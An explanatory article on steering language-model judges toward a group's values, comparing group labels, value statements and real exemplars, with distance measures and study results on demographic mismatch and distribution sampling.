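# Steering AI Judges with Many Real Judgments from Members of a Group

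## A judge that is told whose values to apply

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program that predicts text) used to rate, compare or approve texts or actions. It does work that human raters would otherwise do, such as picking the better of two chatbot replies, grading how offensive a comment is, or deciding whether a software agent may take its next step. People disagree on matters of taste and morals, so a developer has to choose whose verdicts the judge should give. The developer can name a group in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The developer can also fill the prompt with judgments by the judge's adherents, the real people who belong to the group, or hold the value system, that the judge should represent. Few researchers have tested this second method on judges with hundreds of judgments from one group. Much of the evidence comes from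 models that predict how a group answered an opinion survey, or how one annotator (a person who labels texts for researchers) rated an item.

### How a verdict becomes training feedback

The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes AI judges used as evaluators, which score another language model's writing, from those used as annotators, which label text from other sources. Evaluators matter more for the values of future models because their scores can be used as training feedback.

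A computer can't check whether advice to a grieving user was good the way it can check a sum or run a program against tests, so developers train on somebody's opinion of the advice. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a number as its reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in detail. The judge scores each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected score, Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to score x. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the reward is 6.7. The model being trained writes eight answers to the same instruction. The algorithm subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one, divides by their standard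 deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely.

Because of that subtraction, a judge that scores every answer one point lower trains the same model. The judge's ranking of the answers does affect training. If two groups of people would rank the eight answers differently, the choice of judge determines which kind of answer the model learns to write.

Usually one judge, or one set of raters, serves everybody. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), this practice assumes that a broadly acceptable standard exists and that a small central group can determine it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that disagreement then "collapses into the majority signal". Experiments support this concern. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment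 Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied who gave the feedback, the rating scale and the rule for combining disagreeing raters, and the trained models differed.

A developer might well want a judge that rates replies as a particular group would, either to train a model for that group or to predict how its members would react to a reply. But a closer match may not always be better. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that matching some groups faithfully would mean matching racist views, and that steering could deepen polarization.

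### Ways of telling the judge

Suppose a chatbot has advised a couple to live together before they marry. The judge must rate the reply as not at all, slightly, fairly or very objectionable. The developer wants the rating that regular churchgoers would give. The invented prompts below differ only in the text before the reply and the four answers.

| What the judge receives | Text ahead of the item |
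|---|---|
| No information | (nothing) |
| Group label | Answer as a regular churchgoer would. |
| Written statement of values | Judge by these values. Marriage is a promise for life. Advice should leave room for a person's own conscience. |
| Exemplars: one member's judgments | One churchgoer rated earlier replies. "Sign a prenuptial agreement": very. "Skip the baptism for the match": fairly. Rate the next reply as this person would. |
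| Exemplars: judgments pooled from many members | 200 churchgoers rated earlier replies; their commonest rating follows each. "Sign a prenuptial agreement": slightly. "Skip the baptism for the match": very. Rate the next reply as this group would. |
| Exemplars: the group's answer shares | 200 churchgoers rated earlier replies. "Sign a prenuptial agreement": not at all 35%, slightly 40%, fairly 18%, very 7%. "Skip the baptism for the match": 5%, 15%, 30%, 50%. Estimate the shares for the next reply. |

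Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, write the same options as conditional probabilities. With Y for the rating, X for the item and r for a rater, they compare P(Y | X, ∅), where the model is given no information about the rater, with P(Y | X, D(r)) for demographics, P(Y | X, V(r)) for a written profile of the rater's values, and P(Y | X, Eₙ(r)) for n of the rater's past ratings. In their notation, the no-information case is the average over all raters, which is a reasonable aim for their models because they fitted them to the ratings. An off-the-shelf judge without a label or exemplars (an unconditioned judge) is not guaranteed to match that average, and its ratings may be closer to those of some groups than others.

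Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of label: the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, the group in a short free-text biography, and a plain instruction to pretend to be a member. In each case the model has to infer the members' opinions from whatever it associates with the group's name, and those associations are often misleading. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that observed judgments are stronger evidence of what people prefer than descriptors, which indicate who the people are.

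A judge can also be given a written statement of values. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's post-training aims for behavior that fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and a developer could give a judge a similar document. The statement can also be much narrower. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) mentions an earlier medical triage system that used prompts without examples to steer a model along six ethical and moral attributes. Sorensen and colleagues have a language model write the statement by summarizing a rater's past ratings.

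A statement of values is weak when two of those values conflict. The churchgoers' statement in the table favors both lifelong marriage and individual conscience, and it doesn't settle which should take priority when a couple asks about moving in together. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that two groups can hold the same values and still rank them differently in practice. An exemplar, meaning an item together with the judgment that real people gave it, records a case in which people weighed the conflicting values.

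Exemplars work through in-context learning, a model's use of examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the internal numbers set by training). A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. If that text contains twenty replies, each followed by a rating, the model becomes more likely to give the twenty-first a rating that continues the pattern. Each exemplar is called a shot. "Few-shot" means a handful of exemplars, and "many-shot" means dozens to thousands, up to the limit of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A developer can change whose values the judge applies immediately by swapping one group's exemplars for another's, whereas a model with the values trained in often needs complete retraining when they change, as Chen and colleagues note. Models differ in how well they follow examples, and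 chat training changes how they use them.

### Three kinds of exemplar

Experiments described as using "examples from a group" often differ in what counts as an example. In the table, one member finds a prenuptial agreement "very" objectionable, the group at large finds it "slightly" objectionable, and 35% of the group don't mind it at all.

Sorensen and colleagues use one member's judgments to predict that same person's next rating. The target is a single answer, to the extent that people are consistent with themselves. To represent a group, a developer can run the judge once for each of many members and average the results. This is laborious, but the members need not have rated the same items.

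Pooled judgments come from many people who rated the same items. Chen and colleagues collected such ratings from 544 people across four demographic groups and organized them into "scenario banks". Each scenario contains a user's request, several possible responses, and individual ratings of every response. Averaging a group's ratings for each response shows which one the group prefers, and the spread around the average indicates how settled that preference is. Their system then picks examples for each group separately. The system steers a model that writes replies, so it is indirect evidence about judges.

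A prompt can show how a group's members disagree by giving the share who chose each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, show a model five survey questions similar to the one it must answer, each with the percentage of the group that chose each answer. In a sample task from the version for human participants, participants see that 69% of Gen Z had heard a lot about driverless cars and 78% expected professional drivers to lose their jobs. They then estimate how Gen Z answered a question about traffic deaths and injuries. The prompt also names the group, so comparing it with a prompt that gives only the group's name tests the effect of adding answer shares to a label.

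Comparing the number of shots across the three kinds can be misleading. One exemplar from an opinion poll can summarize the answers of a thousand people, while one past rating records a single annotator's judgment, so five poll exemplars may carry far more information about a group than fifty ratings.

### Why the target is a distribution

Churchgoers don't all think the same of the reply about living together, so their opinion is best reported as a set of percentages. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who give each possible answer to an item. Santurkar and colleagues compute it from survey data as D(q) = Σ wₕF(h, q), where F(h, q) is respondent h's answer to question q. The weights wₕ add up to 1 and can correct for people the survey over- or under-sampled.

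Meister and colleagues show how a single "correct" answer can misrepresent a group. Asked whether a person must believe in God to be good and moral, 54.8% of respondents to an American survey called it important and 45.2% did not. If the majority answer counts as correct, a model that always answers "important" gets full marks, even though nearly half the respondents answered differently. A single answer also assumes that everyone in the group agrees, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* says this assumption can lead to profiling and stereotypes.

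Averages can also hide differences in how opinions are spread within a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which tests judges against real annotators, gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-step scale. The men all chose the second or third step. Two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest, yet both groups have the same mean. Four raters per group give only a rough picture of men and women in general. Still, a training reward based on the expected score, like the one Liu and colleagues use, would be identical for these two groups. Even if a judge predicts the distribution of opinions perfectly, such a reward uses only the mean, so a developer who wants the offended minority to count has to build the reward differently.

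A judge that imitates a group's ratings therefore has two aims, which Wu and Bodhwani distinguish. Steerable pluralism is faithfulness to a specified perspective, and distributional pluralism is matching how often each answer occurs in a population. Matching the population as a whole is not enough. In their example, two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps these probabilities. Its overall split is still the correct 50–50, but it is badly wrong about both groups. There is still fairly little work on the distributional aim. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds many audits of misalignment but few attempts to align a model's outputs with a human distribution.

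Comparing the judge with the group also requires a distribution of the judge's answers. Santurkar and colleagues take the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters and rescale them to add up to 1, as do Occhipinti and colleagues. Meister and colleagues also ask the model to write out percentages or a sequence of thirty sampled answers. These methods can give different results for the same model.

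### Two distances

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over all the answers k.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap, and can be read as the share of probability placed on the wrong answers. Meister and colleagues prefer it to Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, because the latter becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that some respondents chose.

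Total variation ignores the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everybody replies "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both score 1, although the first is plainly closer. Earth mover's distance (also called 1-Wasserstein distance) repairs this by weighting the probability that must move by the number of steps it moves. On a scale with K steps,

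EMD(P, Q) = Σ |Fₖ − Gₖ|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1,

where Fₖ and Gₖ are the running totals of P and Q up to step k. On a four-step scale the two imaginary models score 1 and 3.

Now give the churchgoers, and two judges of the reply about living together, some invented figures.

| | Not at all | Slightly | Fairly | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Judge with a label | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
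| Judge with exemplars | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The four differences for the judge with a label are 0.08, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.45. They add up to 0.90, and total variation is half of that, 0.45. The differences for the judge with exemplars are 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.07, so its total variation is 0.12.

The earth mover's distance here is the sum of the gaps between two sets of running totals. The churchgoers' running totals are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.85. The judge with a label has running totals of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, so the gaps are 0.08, 0.40 and 0.45, and the distance is 0.93. Its verdicts are therefore almost a full step too severe on average. The judge with exemplars has running totals of 0.08, 0.38 and 0.78, so the gaps are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.07, and the distance is 0.21.

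A test that checks only the most common answer would not show the improvement. The churchgoers' most common answer is "slightly", while the first judge's is "very" and the second's is "fairly", so both judges would fail.

Published figures need care to compare, because researchers don't all use the same measure. Meister and colleagues report total variation, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues convert earth mover's distance (EMD) into a similarity, 1 − EMD/(K − 1), where higher is better. The two judges score 0.69 and 0.93 on that scale. Earth mover's distance also requires ordered answers. Options such as "refused" don't fit into that order, so Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and compare them separately. Total variation is the natural choice for answers with no order.

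## What a group label does to a judge's verdicts

A group label takes only one line of prompt, so exemplars are worth collecting only if they work better than the label. Occhipinti and colleagues ran the closest test of labelled judges, comparing 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with human annotators. The judges rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, or how polite workplace emails were, on a five-point scale. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

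Each judge rated the texts once with no label and again with a line above the question such as "You are 35 to 39 years old". A label named one trait or two. The researchers scored both verdicts against the ratings of annotators with those traits, using the similarity 1 − EMD/(K − 1). The effect of the label is the change in that similarity:

Δs = s(labelled judge, group) − s(unconditioned judge, group).

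A positive Δs means the label brought the judge closer to the group. On a five-step scale, a Δs of −0.01 means the earth mover's distance grew by 0.04 steps.

### Who gains and who loses

Eleven of the judges were base models, which are trained only to predict text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow instructions and chat. Labels improved 10 of the 11 base models, and the average gain across all 11 was 0.014. Pooled together, the base models moved closer to every group. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five answers, so this gain might have come from a slight improvement in the shape of that spread. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked how often the judge's top answer was the group's most common one, and that gain was larger, at 0.032.

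Among the instruction-tuned judges, labels helped five, made no difference to two and harmed five. The average effect was close to zero, but the direction varied by group. Labels improved the match with White annotators, men, and people whose education ended at high school or college. They worsened it for women, Asian and Black annotators, and people with graduate degrees. Labelling a judge as Black lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.033, the largest loss for any single trait.

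Group labels reduced the judge's match with annotators mostly on offensiveness. The match fell by 0.074, or about 0.3 of a step, for Black annotators, and by 0.035 each for Asian annotators and for women. Combining two traits didn't help, and the match for Black women fell by 0.087. The match didn't fall for any minority group on politeness.

These losses widened an existing gap, since most of the instruction-tuned judges matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones even without a label. Part of this initial gap arose because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When the researchers kept one random rating per group, the gap shrank, but every instruction-tuned judge still matched White annotators better than Black ones. This problem affects the estimate of the label's effect less, because the labelled and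 unlabelled verdicts are compared with the same human ratings. Resampling both the annotators and the judges gave a 95% interval of −0.048 to −0.020 for the loss on Black annotators.

Rewording the label as a short mock interview, in which the model stated its own traits before it answered, made the results worse. For instruction-tuned judges, this change lowered Δs by a further 0.020 on average and made Δs negative for all sixteen groups.

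Instruction-tuned models are still the better judges for this purpose. Without labels, they were 0.077 closer to the annotators than the base models were, more than five times the improvement that labels gave the base models.

### Why the label misses

A faithful label would shift the judge's average rating by as much as the group's actual average differs from everyone else's. The table compares the shift with the actual difference for the instruction-tuned judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' data. Ratings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

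| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from label | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |

The researchers infer that a label shifts the ratings overall, in a direction not reliably tied to the group it names. The label improves the ratings if this shift happens to bring them closer to the human ratings and worsens them otherwise. The politeness results fit this account well. Judges without a label rated the emails too low, at 0.38 on average against 0.58 for the annotators, so almost any upward shift was an improvement. But only 5 of the 11 labels shifted the judges' ratings in the direction the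 group actually differs. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than the average annotator did, but the Asian label made the judges rate them as more polite. The offensiveness results for gender also fit, because women's ratings are almost exactly average and the label for women still raised the judges' ratings by 0.039.

The effect of race labels on offensiveness ratings fits this pattern less well. The labels for Black and White annotators both moved the judges in the right direction but overshot by about half, which looks more like exaggeration of a real difference than a shift made regardless of the group's views. The overshoot is too small to explain all of the lost alignment, and the rest probably comes from where the judges started. For example, if annotators as a whole rate a set of comments at 0.22, Black annotators at 0.27, and the unlabelled judge at 0.35 (the judge's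 figure is invented), the judge starts out 0.08 too severe for Black annotators. A label that added exactly the right difference, 0.05, would take the judge to 0.40 and make it 0.13 too severe. The actual shift of 0.08 takes it to 0.43, which doubles the original error. This explanation is supported by a strong correlation across judges and labels between how much a label raised the offensiveness ratings and how much alignment the judge lost (r = −0.93 between the rise in ratings and the change in alignment).

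A judge can make two kinds of error. It can misjudge the text itself, which makes its verdicts less accurate for every group, or it can miss how one group differs from the others. Larger models are better at judging the text. Among the instruction-tuned judges, similarity to the annotators rose steeply with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.85), but the benefit from a label was unrelated to size (r = 0.016). This suggests that scale improves a judge's sense of how offensive a comment is in general but does little to improve its understanding of particular groups. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so this is weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models.

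A label can also erase disagreement inside the group. One of the four women who rated the Reddit comment described earlier chose the highest step. With the label "woman", the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the lowest step a probability of 0.84 and the highest step practically none. A judge like this would give the offended woman practically no weight. This is one comment with four raters, however, and the label lowered the verdict here, though it usually raises it.

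*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported parts of this pattern. It compared the ratings of nine models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, along with some later small ones, with the average rating of each group. All nine models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Naming the group reduced GPT-3.5's errors on how offensive Black annotators found a comment, made no difference to GPT-4's on the same task, and increased both models' errors on how polite Black annotators found an email. The two studies are not independent, because both take their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same dataset. The newer study adds the comparison of whole distributions and the matched base models.

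### Labelled respondents in opinion surveys

Many more studies use group labels to make a model imitate survey respondents. The prompt usually describes one person by several traits, called a persona, and the model answers as that person. These studies are indirect evidence about judges, because the model gives the respondent's own opinions instead of rating a text.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) provide the clearest measurement of exaggeration in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American social survey and to the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. For each question they computed η², the share of the variation in answers that a trait accounts for. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they accounted for up to 67% in the models' answers. On whether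 women should stay at home, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models.

Those are extreme cases. The median excess in η² was mostly between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model, the survey and the form of the prompt. But the excess was positive for nearly every combination of question and group, and it changes conclusions. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents at different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the model's respondents differed by 74. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which agrees with the finding that using a larger model doesn't fix the problems with labelled judges.

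Chen, Zhu and Zheng also compared the models with a lookup table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. No model predicted individuals better than the table, and on the World Values Survey all of them did worse, by 11 to 22 percentage points. A developer who already has enough survey answers to build such a table gains nothing from a labelled model on those questions, but a judge has to rate new texts, which the table can't do.

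*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the party label in a persona. Models answered a question, read a briefing and answered again. Changing only the party, while keeping twelve other traits the same, changed the briefing's effect by 0.38 points for personas with the demographics of Democrats, about three times the 0.13 points for those with the demographics of Republicans.

Longer descriptions don't reliably help either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models personas with eight traits each and tested them on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. Accuracy went from 0.370 to 0.366 for one model and from 0.391 to 0.398 for the other. Random guessing gets 0.273. The results by group don't repeat the pattern of gains for majorities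 and losses for minorities. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 0.347 to 0.366 for people on low incomes and fell from 0.380 to 0.373 for White respondents. Few of the differences between groups' labelled and unlabelled scores were statistically significant, and both models are weak by current standards, but the results are still a reason not to assume that labels always harm the same people.

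### Questions and groups that favor labels

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for personas. The researchers tested six models on four surveys from the United States and Germany, using the questions on which respondents were most divided and most united. With personas of five attributes each, the overall distribution of answers was closer to the real one than without personas, and the improvement was largest on the divided questions. Personas worked better still when the researchers chose the five attributes that correlated most strongly with the answer in the survey data. Letting the model choose the attributes was less effective.

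This seems to contradict the results for judges, where labels did the most harm on offensiveness, the task where the researchers expected group perspectives to matter most. Part of the explanation is that Fröhling and colleagues could build personas from almost everything a respondent had said. In the German survey, 52 of the 582 items were sociodemographic and 224 were about attitudes. A persona made of someone's attitudes is much closer to a set of that person's past judgments than to a label like "Black" or "woman".

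How the answers are scored also matters. A model that answers the same prompt thousands of times gives nearly the same answer every time, so it is bound to score badly on a question that divides people. Varied personas produce varied answers, which alone may bring the total closer to the real distribution. Even personas built from the same five survey items for every question, the five with the most varied answers, beat the prompt without a persona. The study has no comparison with randomly chosen attributes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from variety alone. It also scores the population as a whole, so it can't show whether the answers for any one group were accurate.

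A group label is more useful when the model estimates the group's answers than when it answers as a member. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the percentage of real members who found the comment toxic. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings.

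A model can be quite inaccurate and still estimate a group's view better than the average of five members' ratings. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a single member's yes-or-no rating has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of five ratings has an expected squared error of 0.24/5 = 0.048. A model that is wrong by 20 percentage points has a smaller squared error, 0.04. With ten raters, the expected squared error falls to 0.024, and the ratings are more accurate than the model. But for a developer with only a handful of ratings per text, the group label is a serious alternative.

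A model that didn't use the group label and predicted only how toxic a comment is in general would also have low error, so Amin and colleagues tested whether the models predicted the difference between two groups on each comment. For women and men, the best model's predictions correlated with the real differences at 0.34, similar to the 0.27 for human raters estimating the views of their own gender. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for the human raters and below 0.08 for several models.

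Reasoning before answering often made the estimates worse. In one case, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment insulting men and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Chat training had a mixed effect, similar to the base models' results above. It raised the average bias of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from about 1 percentage point to 10, but made its estimates far less noisy, so its total error fell.

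Labels work best for broad, familiar groups. On a separate dataset of chatbot conversations, Amin and colleagues found that error was generally higher for rarer groups, and that all 16 models had higher error for college-educated Black or Latino women than for college-educated people overall. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general. In American political polling, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) finds that predictions are best for moderates and worse toward either end of the spectrum. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human behavior and found that they struggled more when simulating a specific demographic group.

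## Showing the judge how a whole group answered

A developer who has survey data can add some of the group's real answers to the label. Meister and colleagues measured how much this helps, using the prompts with five answered questions described earlier. Their test, like most of this kind, is about predicting survey answers, but in one dataset people rated book summaries on a four-point scale, which is close to a judge's work.

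### Five answered questions on top of a label

For American opinion, the researchers drew 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of survey questions, with answers from Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White respondents. For world opinion, they took the 100 questions that most divided countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a similar international collection. On one question, 95% of Pakistani respondents said drinking alcohol was not morally acceptable, compared with 6% of Japanese respondents. For the book ratings, 346 people read short summaries and said how likely they were to read each book. The dataset covers 235 books, with about 18 ratings of each from Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

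Five models of the GPT-4 generation predicted the answers with no information about the group, with only a label, or with a label and five exemplars. To choose the exemplars for a question, the researchers found the ten most similar questions and kept the five with the most distinct answer shares. They did this because surveys often repeat a question with slight changes, and a model could do well by copying the answer to a near-duplicate.

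The table shows the total variation distance between the models' percentages and the real ones, averaged over the five models. Lower is better. The last column shows the distance for a guess that gives every answer the same share.

| Dataset | No information | Label | Label and exemplars | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion | 0.414 | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.381 |
| World opinion | not reported | 0.330 | 0.249 | 0.486 |
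| Books | 0.232 | 0.265 | 0.214 | 0.223 |

On American opinion, the label accounts for most of the reduction in error, and adding the exemplars reduces it by only another 0.03 overall. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from them, scoring 0.181 with the label alone and 0.179 with both. Anthropic's Opus went from 0.238 to 0.146, the best result of any model. On world opinion, the exemplars improved every model's score by between 0.067 and 0.093. The models' training data probably contains much more about American Democrats than about the public in most other countries, so the exemplars would add more new information about those countries.

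On books, the label made the predictions worse than giving the models no information, and worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. The models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read the books. Averaged over all the books, 33% of real Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book, and 12% said they were very likely to. With the label, the models predicted 13% and 25%. Exemplars made both gaps much smaller.

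Even with exemplars, the models barely beat equal shares on books. Part of the remaining error comes from the human data, because 18 ratings give only a rough estimate of what a group thinks. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn at random from the real book distributions differ from them by 0.115 on average. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so for 18 ratings it is about 0.115 × √(30/18) ≈ 0.15. A model that predicted the views of Democrats in general exactly would still score around 0.15, so the improvement from 0.265 to 0.214 is more substantial than it looks.

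Crowd workers did the same task for the American questions and the books. Their error was 0.250, while the five models' errors on those two datasets ranged from 0.204 to 0.259. Assigning equal shares to every answer gave an error of 0.302 on the same datasets (the often-quoted 0.363 covers all three). Exemplars also reduced the workers' error on books, from about 0.28 to 0.24, but belonging to the group made no significant difference to their error. Meister and colleagues point out that matching these workers is a modest achievement, because people are known to be poor at predicting the opinions of the opposing party.

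The researchers report that exemplars significantly helped the human guessers and every model except GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 showed no significant gain when the models wrote out sampled answers, but it improved on all three datasets when it gave percentages.

### What the exemplars could be teaching

The exemplars on books may have worked because five books that a third of Democrats would almost certainly not read were enough to show the model that most people don't want to read most books. That would correct the predictions for Republicans just as well, and it has nothing to do with what distinguishes the two parties. Showing the model another group's answers under the same label would test this. If the predictions improved just as much, the model would be learning from the exemplars how people use the scale, and little about the group.

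A later study comes close to this control but doesn't provide it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) reused the three datasets and followed the structure of Meister and colleagues' prompts. Their label-only prompt also contains five answered questions, taken from a random group, but it describes them as only showing the format and instructs the model not to follow their percentages. The prompt with exemplars replaces them with the target group's answers and describes these as giving insight into the group. The two prompts therefore differ both in whose answers they contain and in whether the model may use them.

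Meister and colleagues' test doesn't show how well exemplars would work alone, because every prompt with exemplars also had the label. We also can't assume that a result from five exemplars would hold for hundreds. And the models estimated how a group's answers were divided, whereas a judge often has to give a single verdict on a new case.

### Three ways to get percentages out of a model

The errors in the table above come from percentages that the models wrote out. The next table compares them with the errors from the other two formats, the probabilities of the answer letters (token probabilities) and sequences of 30 written answers. Its figures are averages over the three datasets and over labelled prompts with and without exemplars. Anthropic did not make token probabilities available.

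| Model | Token probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Changing the format reduced GPT-4's error by 0.32, about ten times the average gain from exemplars on American opinion. When the estimates are read from token probabilities, all three models do worse than assigning every answer an equal share, which scores 0.363. A researcher who used only token probabilities would conclude that the models contain almost no information about these groups.

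Token probabilities are a poor match for a group's spread of answers because they concentrate on one or two answers. The invented churchgoers from earlier split 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 on the reply about living together, from "not at all" to "very" objectionable. A judge that puts all its probability on "slightly" picks their most common answer, but its total variation distance is 0.60. A judge that simply gives each answer 0.25 gets closer, with a distance of 0.25.

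Much of this error comes from overconfidence. Meister and colleagues flattened the token probabilities by a fixed amount for each dataset and prompt type, which keeps the answers in the same order, and GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273. They needed the true answers to find the right amount, so the result helps explain the error more than it offers a way to fix it. Flattening also did little for Llama, whose error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

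A sequence of 30 answers drawn perfectly from the true distribution would still score 0.115, so the gap between the last two columns overstates how badly the models sample.

Stated percentages are spread too evenly across the answers, while token probabilities are too concentrated. *Speak vs. Know* measured spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one answer gets everything and 1 when all answers get equal shares. Across six models, the average was 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated percentages, compared with 0.75 for people. On the World Values Survey, the two formats were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer, so stated percentages were better mostly because the shape of their distribution was closer to that of people's answers.

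A flat prediction, which gives every answer about the same share, can be mistaken for knowledge of a group whose opinions happen to be evenly divided. Without a label, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 matched Mongolia's answers more closely than those of 64 of the 65 other countries and regions in the survey, although it was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Its similarity to Mongolia was 0.888, but predicting exactly equal shares would have scored 0.863. The model's score for the United States was about the same, 0.892, but equal shares would have scored only 0.800. Any test of exemplars should therefore report the equal-shares score for each group.

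When a judge gives training feedback, distributions that are too flat do less harm than ones that are too concentrated. If the judge mixes every distribution with the same proportion of equal shares, all the expected scores move toward the middle of the scale by the same factor. The training method described earlier cancels this effect completely, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. But it can't recover the information lost when probabilities are too concentrated. Suppose churchgoers rate a second reply 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, which makes it half a step less objectionable on average than the first. "Slightly" is the most common answer to both, so a judge that puts all the probability on the most common answer gives both replies the same score.

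The formats can also disagree about the verdict. With a label, three models' stated percentages and token probabilities favored different answers on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. *Speak vs. Know* treats this as a defect, since a developer who tests the percentages and then deploys the model to pick single answers hasn't tested how it picks them. The study proposes using a weighted average of the two distributions. The average agreed with the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but its distance from human opinion was 0.338, up from 0.288. That makes the average worse for a developer who only wants to know what the group thinks. Such a developer can avoid the disagreement by taking the verdict from the stated percentages too, though this requires a longer output.

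### Why stating is easier than sampling

Models sample poorly even when the prompt gives the right probabilities. Meister and colleagues told GPT-4 how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it for a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the stated odds, but it came much closer when it wrote out percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to return A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it returned A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. Yet it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution in one reply. They also asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, without giving any probabilities. It picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%.

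Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, doesn't solve this. A model gives each possible token a score, and if the top answer's score is g higher than the next one's, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T) to 1. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, g was about 14. A 70/30 split means odds of 2.33 to 1, or e^0.85, so producing one would take a temperature of about 14/0.85 ≈ 16.5. OpenAI allows at most 2, where the odds are still e^7, or about 1,100 to 1.

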